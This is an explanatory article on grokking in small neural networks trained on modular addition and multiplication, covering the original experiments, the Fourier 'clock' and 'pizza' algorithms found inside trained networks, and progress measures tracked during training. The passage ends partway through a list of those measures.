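# Grokking in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and what it shows about sudden gains in capability

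## The modular arithmetic experiment and the first report of grokking

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples, keeps failing on examples it has never seen, and then, after much further training, starts to answer nearly all of those correctly. Researchers first described it in small networks trained on arithmetic tables, which remain the setting where they understand it best. It matters beyond arithmetic because large language models sometimes have abilities that smaller ones lack, and researchers dispute whether such gains are real changes in the model or effects of how people measure it. When the arithmetic table is small enough, researchers can examine the network's internal workings directly.

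### The task

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Pick a whole number p, add two numbers between 0 and p − 1, and keep only the remainder after division by p. On a clock with five hours, 3 + 4 makes 7, and 7 leaves the remainder 2. The whole task for p = 5 fits into a small table:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
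| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Experimenters use a larger p, usually a prime and most often 97 or 113. Addition works just as well when p is not prime, but division needs a prime p so that every nonzero number has an inverse.

A person can fill in the table easily because they already know what the numerals mean. The network gets each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4, or that 112 is large. If 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are renamed D, K, A, T and M, then 3 + 4 = 2 becomes "T and M give A". The network has to fill the blanks in a table of letters using the cells it is given. In *Grokking*, the paper that first reported the effect, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare this to solving a Sudoku.

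The experimenter draws a random share of the p × p pairs for training (the training fraction) and holds out the rest as the test set. For p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, so a training fraction of 30% means about 3,830 pairs for training and nearly 9,000 for testing.

This split counts (3, 4) and (4, 3) as separate pairs, though they have the same answer, so it often puts one in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. At a training fraction of 30%, about 30% of the test pairs have a mirror image in the training set, and a network that treats both orders alike will get those right without having learned addition. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) removes the overlap by keeping one order of each pair and dropping doubles such as (3, 3), which cuts the table for p = 113 to 6,328 pairs.

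### The network and its training

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a particularly plain network on this task. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a single layer. It takes three symbols, "a", "b" and "=", and works as follows:

1. The *embedding* turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. These lists start out random and change in training.
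2. Four *attention* heads carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=", in proportions that depend on the symbols.
3. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) of 512 units works on what has arrived there. Each unit forms a weighted sum and puts out zero if the sum is negative.
4. A last set of weights produces p scores, the *logits*, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer.

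The standard softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the correct answer gets probability q, the cross-entropy loss on that example is −ln q, which is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Training lowers the average of this loss over the training pairs. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the fraction of examples on which the correct answer has the highest logit, by any margin. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/p, the chance level, which is about 0.9% for p = 113. Spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. For example, if the correct answer rises from a probability of 1% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%, the loss drops from 4.6 to 0.9, but the example still counts as wrong.

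A network overfits when it does well on its training pairs and badly on the others. The loss doesn't penalize this because it is computed only on the training pairs, and a network with more than 200,000 weights is large enough to store 3,830 answers one by one.

At each training step, an optimiser moves every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Most grokking experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each weight's move according to its recent gradients and separately applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. Nanda and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.001 and the decay coefficient to 1, so weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. Without gradient updates, a weight would halve in about 700 steps. They compute each step on the whole training set, so each step is one epoch (one pass through the training data).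 With p = 113 and a training fraction of 30%, their five networks had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

### The first report

Power and colleagues at OpenAI posted their paper in January 2022. The term "grokking" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which to grok something is to understand it completely. The group's transformer had two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings. They trained it on about a dozen operations. Most used the numbers modulo 97, including addition, subtraction, division and polynomials such as x² + xy + y², and the others combined permutations of five objects.

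The run that made grokking famous trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. The group had switched off weight decay and raised the training limit tenfold from its usual 100,000 steps to show how late generalisation can begin, so this run is not good evidence that a thousandfold delay is typical. (Whether grokking needs weight decay at all is a separate dispute.) They also plotted the curves on a logarithmic time axis, which compresses a rise lasting hundreds of thousands of steps into a short stretch of the graph.

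Test loss in the same run behaved more strangely than accuracy, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again. The rise means that the network was assigning less and less probability to the right answers. Its accuracy could hardly fall as a result, because it was already near zero. Machine-learning researchers already used the term double descent for a curve that falls, rises and falls again. Power and colleagues suspected that theirs was something else, because the second fall came so long after the training loss had become tiny and because accuracy never dipped.

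Their most informative measurements concern the amount of training data. They used the group S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the "sum" of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other. The table has 14,400 cells. In ordinary supervised learning, less training data means a worse final result. Here the final result stayed at 100% over a range of training fractions, but reaching it took longer with less data. Near a training fraction of 25 to 30%, reducing the fraction by one percentage point raised the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. These increases compound, so a reduction of five points would multiply the number of steps by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended, if anything, to shrink with less data, so almost all the added delay came after the network had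 fit the training set.

They compared ways of training on the same S₅ table. Weight decay was especially effective, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most other interventions. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less, and so did adding noise to the training steps. The network generalised only if the learning rate was within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

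The network failed to generalise on some operations. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised the training pairs but did not generalise within the step limit at any training fraction up to 95%. Success did not depend only on how simple the rule was, since the network learned an awkward operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. Operations that give the same answer in either order tended to need less data than similar operations where order matters, perhaps because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

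In another test, the group replaced some of the training answers with false ones. Every run still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the false answers, and up to 1,000 of them did little harm to performance on the test set. You can therefore tell very little about what a network of this size has learned from perfect training accuracy, because it can learn a rule along with a long list of exceptions.

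### What counts as grokking

Grokking here means a rise in accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also requires this long delay, so high final test accuracy alone does not count as grokking.

The delay between fitting the training data and generalising depends on the set-up. Power and colleagues typically found a gap when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. Nanda and colleagues, with p = 113, saw grokking when they trained on between 30 and 50% of the data. At 60% or more, their networks generalised immediately, and at 10 or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. They also define grokking more strictly than Power and colleagues,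 excluding runs in which training and test loss improve together without first diverging.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) measures the delay as the number of steps between when a network first reaches 99% training accuracy and when it first reaches 99% test accuracy. The main run used a two-layer MLP instead of a transformer, trained on addition modulo 97 with a training fraction of 20%, and had a delay of 32,000 steps. Of four more runs with different random starting weights, three had delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps, and one did not reach 99% test accuracy within 400,000 steps. The delay from a single run is therefore weak evidence.

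In Manir and Rupa's main run, test accuracy was 19.9% before the jump. They describe this as near chance, but with 97 possible answers, chance is about 1%. Mirror pairs probably account for the difference. The MLP first sums the embeddings of its two inputs, so it gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a). At a training fraction of 20%, about a fifth of the held-out pairs are mirror images of training pairs, so memorisation alone would give a test accuracy of roughly 20%.

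### Multiplication as addition under other names

The famous run used modular division, but most later work uses addition. The two are almost the same problem for a network that receives numbers only as arbitrary symbols.

Take p = 5 and keep doubling from 1, always reducing modulo 5: 1, 2, 4, 3, and then 1 again. Every nonzero number turns up exactly once, so each is a power of 2:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
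|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For 3 × 4, the exponents are 3 and 2, which add up to 5. The powers repeat after four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to 1, which is the exponent of 2. Direct calculation gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 5 is therefore addition modulo 4 with the symbols renamed.

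The same holds for every prime p. Some number g, called a primitive root, has powers that run through all the nonzero numbers modulo p before repeating after p − 1 steps. Since gˣ · gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p amounts to adding their exponents modulo p − 1, and dividing amounts to subtracting them. Only zero is left out, because it is not a power of g. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network from the start, so replacing each one with its exponent makes no difference.

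The experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division modulo 97 needed about the same amount of data. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) replaces addition with multiplication in an otherwise identical transformer, at four primes between 53 and 97, and reports grokking in all 20 runs. Results on division and multiplication are therefore directly relevant to addition, but they are hardly independent evidence that grokking extends to other kinds of task. That evidence has to come from cases such as S₅.

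### Emergent abilities and the axes of a jump

Grokking drew wide attention partly because of a debate about much larger networks. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. One of their examples is ordinary arithmetic. On problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, before accuracy jumped at the 13-billion-parameter model.

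Wei and colleagues measured scale by computation and number of parameters. Nanda and colleagues use "emergence" more broadly, for new capabilities that arise from more parameters, more data or more training steps. The broader sense is the useful one for comparing a toy network with a language model. In this sense, an ability is emergent if performance stays near chance up to some scale of model, data or training, and is well above chance beyond it. But one then has to say whether a jump appears with model size, data or training, because curves plotted against each have different meanings.

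Grokking in the original sense is a jump over the course of training. The curve follows a single network, and the experimenter can save its weights as often as she likes to examine what happened in between. A curve over the amount of data compares separate networks, each trained on a different fraction of the table. A curve over model size also compares separate networks, usually a handful with large gaps in size between them, and examining those gaps requires training more networks. One can also vary the number of tasks, for instance by training a network on the tables of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and so on, and measuring how many tables it needs before it can complete the table of a rule it has not seen.

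These axes are not independent. In the S₅ experiment, less data meant a longer wait. If every run stops at 100,000 steps, the networks with too little data count as failures, and a plot of final accuracy against training fraction shows a threshold. The position of that threshold depends partly on when training stops, and longer training moves it to a smaller fraction. In language models, the size at which an ability appears similarly depends on how the models are built and trained, and other methods may produce it at a smaller size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, performed near chance while Google's PaLM, with 62 billion, did better than chance. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

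Their definition also leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent when accuracy jumps but a finer measure improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the literature, raises this question explicitly. It is hard to settle by inspection for a language model, but much easier for modular addition.

### Why study a toy

The plainest reason is that the experiments run quickly. The 400,000-step main run of Manir and Rupa took 611 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor. Because single runs can vary as much as theirs did, researchers almost have to do many of them. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) reports that changing only the floating-point environment, which affects how the computer rounds numbers, switched 16 to 19% of runs between grokking and not grokking, while the overall rate of grokking stayed statistically the same.

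The table is also finite. A language model's score on a benchmark is an estimate from a sample of questions, and some of those questions may have leaked into the training data. With p = 113, the experimenter can test the network on every pair outside the training set and knows exactly which pairs went into it. Ootani also computes the best accuracy that any learner could reach on a given split. In addition over ten digits, for example, if no training pair has a certain digit as its first number, the training set contains no evidence of what that digit's symbol does in that position, so no learner can work out the answers in that row. None of 144 runs, with networks from 12,000 to 50 million parameters, significantly exceeded its computed ceiling. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers only tables of about a hundred cells. But the ceiling depends on the table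 and the split, not on the network, so an experimenter can use it to tell whether a network failed to learn or the split lacked the information it needed.

Finally, the right answer and the mathematics behind it are known, so someone examining the trained network has a fair idea of what a correct method might look like and can check the weights against it. Power and colleagues saw an early sign of such a method when they made a two-dimensional plot of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. When they joined each number to the one 8 places further on, the line went round in a circle.

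## How a trained network adds: rotations at a few frequencies

The circle that Power and colleagues saw in their output weights can be explained by placing the numbers 0 to 96 around a circle with 12/97 of a turn, instead of 1/97, from each number to the next. Eight such steps make 96/97 of a turn, one place short of a full turn, so numbers eight apart end up as neighbours. A network that has numbers on a circle can add them by adding their angles, and this gives the correct remainder because a full turn leads back to the start. Nanda and colleagues traced the calculation through the weights of their one-layer transformer for p = 113 and showed that it adds in this way.

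### The algorithm step by step

Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and write w for 2πk/p. The number a then has the angle wa, and the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Raising a by 1 turns the point by k/p of a full turn. Raising it by p turns the point k times around and back to where it was, so the angle depends only on the remainder. The network works with a handful of values of k at once, its key frequencies, and at each of them it does the following:

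1. The embedding turns a into cos wa and sin wa, and b into cos wb and sin wb. This takes no calculation, because the embedding is a look-up table and training only has to put the right values into it.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these four values into the cosine and sine of the sum, by the angle-addition identities:
 cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
 sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
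3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
 cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.
 For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so this is an ordinary weighted sum.
4. The output weights also add up the results for all key frequencies. Every one of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the largest logit.

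Step 2 is the hard one because it requires multiplying a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b, and no weighted sum of the two can produce their product.

Attention is one place where a transformer can multiply, because each head scales what it carries by a share that depends on the input symbols. In the p = 113 network, the share of attention that each head gives to a is approximately one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, with both waves at a single frequency. Two of the four heads (at frequencies 35 and 52) also carry values at that same frequency, so their output contains the products. The other two heads both have frequency 42, but their waves have opposite signs, so their shares add up to about one for any input. Together they carry over the embeddings at all five key frequencies without multiplying anything. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay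 keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads make up for it.

The MLP presumably produces the products at the remaining frequencies. Its units output zero for negative inputs, which makes their response nonlinear, and a nonlinear function of a sum contains products of the terms. The simplest case is the square, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v².

### Why one frequency is not enough

When p = 7, adding 5 and 4 gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. At k = 1, the number 5 is at 5/7 of a turn and 4 is at 4/7. These add up to 9/7, which is the same position as 2/7, the position of 2. At k = 2, 5 is at 3/7 and 4 is at 1/7. These add up to 4/7, which is the position of 2 at this frequency.

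The table gives the logits for any sum modulo 7 when every frequency has strength 1. Wrong answers on either side of the right one get equal logits. The lead is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest logit of any wrong answer.

| Frequencies | Right answer | 1 off | 2 off | 3 off | Lead | Probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.377 | 31% |
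| k = 1, 2 | 2 | 0.401 | −1.123 | −0.277 | 1.60 | 59% |
| k = 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 85% |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer every time, since every wrong candidate scores below 1. But the lead is small, because the neighbours of the right answer score nearly as high. A second frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so the wrong candidates that score well at k = 1 score badly at k = 2. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. The same is true for any odd prime p when all (p − 1)/2 frequencies are used, so the right answer leads by p/2.

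The problem gets worse as p grows. At p = 113, a single frequency puts the correct answer ahead of the closest wrong one by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Choosing a different k only changes which wrong answer comes that close. At k = 14 it is the candidate 8 places off, whose cosine is 0.998 because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. At k = 35 the same candidate's cosine is −0.990, so adding the two frequencies puts it far behind the correct answer. With the five frequencies that the trained network used, at equal strength, the closest wrong answer is 16 places off and the correct answer leads it by about 2.4.

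A network could also raise its lead by scaling up all its logits. A lead of 4.6 makes the right answer a hundred times as probable as the best wrong one. To reach that lead, the network would have to multiply its logits by about 3,000 with one frequency, or by about 2 with these five. Large factors require large weights, which weight decay shrinks.

### The evidence for p = 113

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves, one cosine and one sine for each frequency, plus a constant. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the trained embedding and found sizable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, whereas random values would have spread over all of them. The later layers used five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

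They then multiplied the weight matrices leading from the MLP units to the logits. Ten wave patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the resulting matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each pattern has a matching combination of MLP units, whose output should be a multiple of cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b). For the cosine at k = 14, they measured 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb, which is about 44 cos w(a + b) by the identity from step 2. For each of the ten combinations, a single multiple of the expected cosine or sine explained between 93 and 98% of the variance.

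For 433 of the 512 individual units, a formula with products of at most two sines and cosines, all at one frequency, explains over 85% of the variance in the unit's activity. A sum of five terms of the form cos w(a + b − c) explains 95% of the variance in the output logits over all 113³ combinations of a, b and c.

A close fit shows that the waves are present, but the network might still get its answers another way. To test this, Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, deleting components and measuring how the loss changed. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting all the other components lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting the ten combinations from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing (4.7).

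The 70% change is small in absolute terms, because the loss was so close to zero that the network answered correctly either way. But its direction shows that the part of the logits outside the key frequencies did nothing useful on unseen pairs. The account is still incomplete for single units, since 79 of the 512 don't closely follow any one frequency. Replacing the other 433 with their fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but left those 79 unchanged.

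The group checked four more runs with different random starting weights. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which differed between runs. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In all four, deleting the key frequencies made the network worse than guessing, and deleting everything else improved it.

### Clock and pizza

A network can use the same circles to carry out step 2 in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm above the "clock" and describe a second one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight a and b equally, so the MLP received only the average of the two embeddings.

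On a circle, the average of two points is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor gives a direction that depends only on the sum, and the first gives a distance from the centre that depends only on the difference. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza, hence the name. Two pairs with the same answer can fall on opposite sides of the centre, so the network has to treat both ends of a line alike. An absolute value is enough for that, and two MLP units can form one between them. The resulting logits are

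|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c),

the clock's logits times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

This factor weakens the pizza algorithm's signal for some pairs of inputs. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have the centre as their midpoint, so the midpoint cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and for those the signal almost vanishes.

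Zhong and colleagues found this signature in the network with fixed attention. When they isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula about 75%. This network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. Besides widening the lead, several frequencies therefore help a pizza network because two numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle usually don't on another.

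A second test measured how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. If the logit depends only on the average of the two embeddings, it must respond the same way to a change in either one. The similarity between the two responses was 99.4% with fixed attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues also varied attention strength and network width between these two designs, and found sharp switches from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves instead of circles. The clock algorithm is well established for the networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, but a small change in design can lead to a different algorithm, and high test accuracy doesn't show which one a network uses.

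### Weights from a formula

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that let a two-layer network, with no attention, add modulo p with 100% accuracy without any training. Gromov also trained networks with various optimisers, with and without regularisation such as weight decay, and they learned approximately the same weights. The formula also covers any rule that first transforms a and b separately and then adds the results, such as a² + b². The network needs nothing extra for this, since its first layer is a look-up table that can hold the cosine for a² as easily as the one for a.

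The construction proves that a very simple network can carry out the whole algorithm. Each of its hidden units alone gives a poor estimate of the answer, but many of them together give a good one. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) work through the algebra that explains why, for trained two-layer networks.

Their main example has p = 23 and 512 hidden units, and they trained it on the complete table to make the weights easier to read. A separate run trained on 75% of the table did grok, and it ended with the same kind of weights. After training, each unit's weights had a single frequency w. The unit's input weight for the number a is a multiple of cos(wa + φ), where the phase φ is how far the wave is shifted. Its output weight for the candidate c is a multiple of cos(wc + ψ), and ψ was twice φ in every unit.

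The reason for the doubling becomes clear if the unit squares its input, which makes the algebra exact. Apart from a constant, the unit then adds to the logit of c

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos w(a + b − c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the one the network needs, and φ cancels out of it only if the output phase is exactly twice the input phase. The other two are noise, and both still contain φ. If a network has many units at the same frequency with phases spread evenly around the circle, the noise terms average out to zero and the useful term adds up. He and colleagues found this even spread in the trained network, with all 11 frequencies represented and all units of similar strength.

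They tested the role of the phases with idealised networks of 128 units. With all frequencies and evenly spread phases, the loss was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised it to 4.82, which is worse than guessing. Using fewer frequencies also raised the loss, to an average of 0.03 with four frequencies and 1.64 with one.

The trained units do not square their input, but this matters little. When He and colleagues replaced the response of a trained network's units with a square or an absolute value, the network still got every answer right. When they used the input itself or its cube instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for p = 23. A unit's usual response is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. The input term cancels across units with evenly spread phases, so the network's answer comes from the absolute-value term.

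The factor in front of the brackets is the square of the one that weakens the pizza algorithm. Even when all frequencies are present, it produces two false peaks, at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the true one. When such a network adds 5 and 4 modulo 7, the correct answer, 2, gets the highest logit, but 3 and 1 get higher logits than the other wrong answers because they are the doubles of 5 and 4 modulo 7. If the weights are large enough, the correct answer's lead still gives it a probability close to 1.

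He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. A unit starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. At each frequency, the input and output waves have some strength and some mismatch between ψ and 2φ. Early in training, a frequency grows faster the stronger it is and the smaller its mismatch, while the mismatch shrinks. A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned therefore outgrows the others until it dominates the unit. If all frequencies start at equal strength, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability.

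The proof assumes squaring units, very small starting weights and training on the complete table. It covers only the beginning of training, so it does not by itself explain a delay. The paper attributes the later stages mainly to weight decay. Experiments with ordinary units gave similar results, except that a little of the signal also appeared at multiples of the winning frequency. The result is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that changing only the random initialization changed the key frequencies.

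### One algorithm or several?

The networks differ in how many frequencies they use. He and colleagues found all 11 available frequencies at p = 23, whereas the transformer for p = 113 used only 5 of 56. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, attribute the difference to the networks' design. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses all the frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or more layers reduces them to a few, and their number grows only with the logarithm of p.

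They prove that a few are enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies drawn at random, all at equal strength. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.4, and the trained networks had between three and five. With these settings, squaring p only doubles the number needed. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs for prime and composite moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, and a logarithmic curve fitted the counts closely. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared at the edge of the range of training settings.

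They claim more broadly that clock, pizza and MLP are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that a number's remainders when divided by numbers without common factors determine it, provided it is smaller than their product. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set, and the two sets have only one member in common. A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to divide by, but a unit with frequency k does something comparable. It responds only to sums within one stretch of its circle, which picks out a set of numbers that are neighbours at that frequency. Other frequencies pick out other sets, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

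McCracken and colleagues present this as a correction to the view that networks find quite different solutions to the same problem. The two sides are partly describing different things. Units from a clock, a pizza and an MLP look alike in which numbers they respond to, once the numbers are reordered by frequency. But the networks still differ in how they form products, as Zhong and colleagues measured, and these differences include the pairs on which a pizza is weak. The abstract algorithm is also loose enough to fit almost any network whose units each follow one wave. Its most testable part is the logarithmic count of frequencies, and the evidence for it is good.

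### Multiplication in the right order

Since multiplication modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents, a network trained on multiplication should show the same few frequencies once the numbers are put in order of their exponents. Earlier researchers who took the Fourier transform of such networks with the numbers in ordinary order saw all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) extended Gromov's formula to multiplication and to sums of many terms, and found that trained networks arrive at weights similar to the formula's.

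Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, used the set-up of Nanda and colleagues but trained the network on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers in ordinary order, the embedding contained all frequencies about equally, and none of the 512 MLP units had over 85% of its energy at a single frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3, the same network's embedding had four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 units had over 85% of their energy at a single frequency.

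One of the four frequencies, 56, is easy to interpret. There are 112 exponents, so each step at this frequency is half a turn, and the wave only separates even exponents from odd ones. A number has an even exponent exactly when it is a perfect square modulo 113. This is an exact division into two sets, of the kind the Chinese remainder theorem uses.

In a workshop paper, Nguyen reports the same pattern, with four to seven key frequencies, for ten primes between 59 and 113. At p = 113, he finds it in about 80% of random starts and does not explain the other 20%. He reports no ablations, so his evidence is a close fit, without the causal tests that exist for addition.

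### The same circles in an image generator

All these networks choose from a list of p answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) instead trained a diffusion model to draw the answer, which it does by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The model received pictures of two handwritten letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to generate the letter for their sum modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the pairs and kept both orders of a pair on the same side of the split, so that reversed training pairs could not inflate the test score.

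The model grokked when each letter had one fixed picture. Its attention layer contained separate waves for a and b at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. In the next layer, products of the two had largely replaced the separate waves. The combinations of these products had the signs that the angle-addition identities require, and the identities explained 87 to 96% of the variance. Networks that don't choose from a fixed list of answers can therefore also use the circle method, although Kim and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply beyond modular addition.

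When Kim and colleagues used 256 different pictures of each letter, the same single-layer design no longer grokked, even when they made it wider. It did grok once they added a layer before the attention layer. The added layer gathered the different pictures of a letter into one cluster, and test accuracy reached 94%. This version removed the noise in 50 steps, and partway through, they replaced the emerging picture with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could still turn it into the right letter if they did this early, but from step 20 onwards it never did, and only cleaned up the wrong letter. The waves inside the network faded over the same steps, so the model did its arithmetic in the first part of the process and drew the letter in the rest.

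## What changes inside the network before test accuracy rises

Once researchers know how the finished network adds, they can look for the same waves in copies saved earlier in training. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, test loss stayed high for about 8,000 epochs after the network had memorised its training pairs. Either the network made no useful progress in that time and then found the solution suddenly, or the solution was developing gradually without affecting the test results.

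### Hidden progress on sparse parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, asked the same question about sparse parities, another task where the loss drops suddenly. The input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits determine the answer. With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the third flips it half the time.

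Barak and colleagues show that the weights move steadily in a useful direction while the loss is still flat, so training is not a blind search through possible sets of bits. For a hidden unit with random starting weights, the first gradient for the weight on bit i is, on average, proportional to the correlation between whether the unit is active and the product of the answer and bit i. The answer is itself the product of the k hidden bits. If bit i is one of them, it cancels out, since a bit times itself is 1, and k − 1 bits remain. If it isn't, the product has k + 1 bits. The activity of a random unit usually correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the weights on the hidden bits get slightly larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, and training amplifies it step by step.

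Barak and colleagues use the term "progress measure" for a quantity, computed from the network's state during training, that helps predict how much longer the network needs to train. Nanda and colleagues adopted the term but dropped the requirement to predict timing. They instead require the measure to change more smoothly than performance, precede the jump and be causally linked to it.

### Separating the two solutions

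Modular addition with a fixed training set is more complicated than parities with fresh examples, because a partly trained network can contain both a memorising and a generalising solution, and its logits are a mixture of the two. Nanda and colleagues separate them with a Fourier transform. For each candidate answer, the logits for all 113 × 113 input pairs form a square table, which a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b. The generalising solution needs only 20 of these waves. They are the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, at each of the five key frequencies. The memorising solution follows no pattern in a and b, so it should be spread over all the waves. If the spread were even, the 20 key waves would contain less than 0.2% of it.

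Nanda and colleagues track four quantities over the course of training:

- *Restricted loss* is the network's loss after they delete everything from the logits except the constant term and the 20 key waves. It is low if the generalising solution works well by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after they delete only the key frequencies from the logits. It is low if the memorising solution works well by itself.
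- The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of incomes, shows how unevenly strength is distributed over the frequencies, both in the embedding and in the matrix that leads from the MLP units to the logits. It equals half the average difference between two strengths, divided by the mean strength. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong, and about 0.91 when 5 of 56 are equally strong and the rest are absent.
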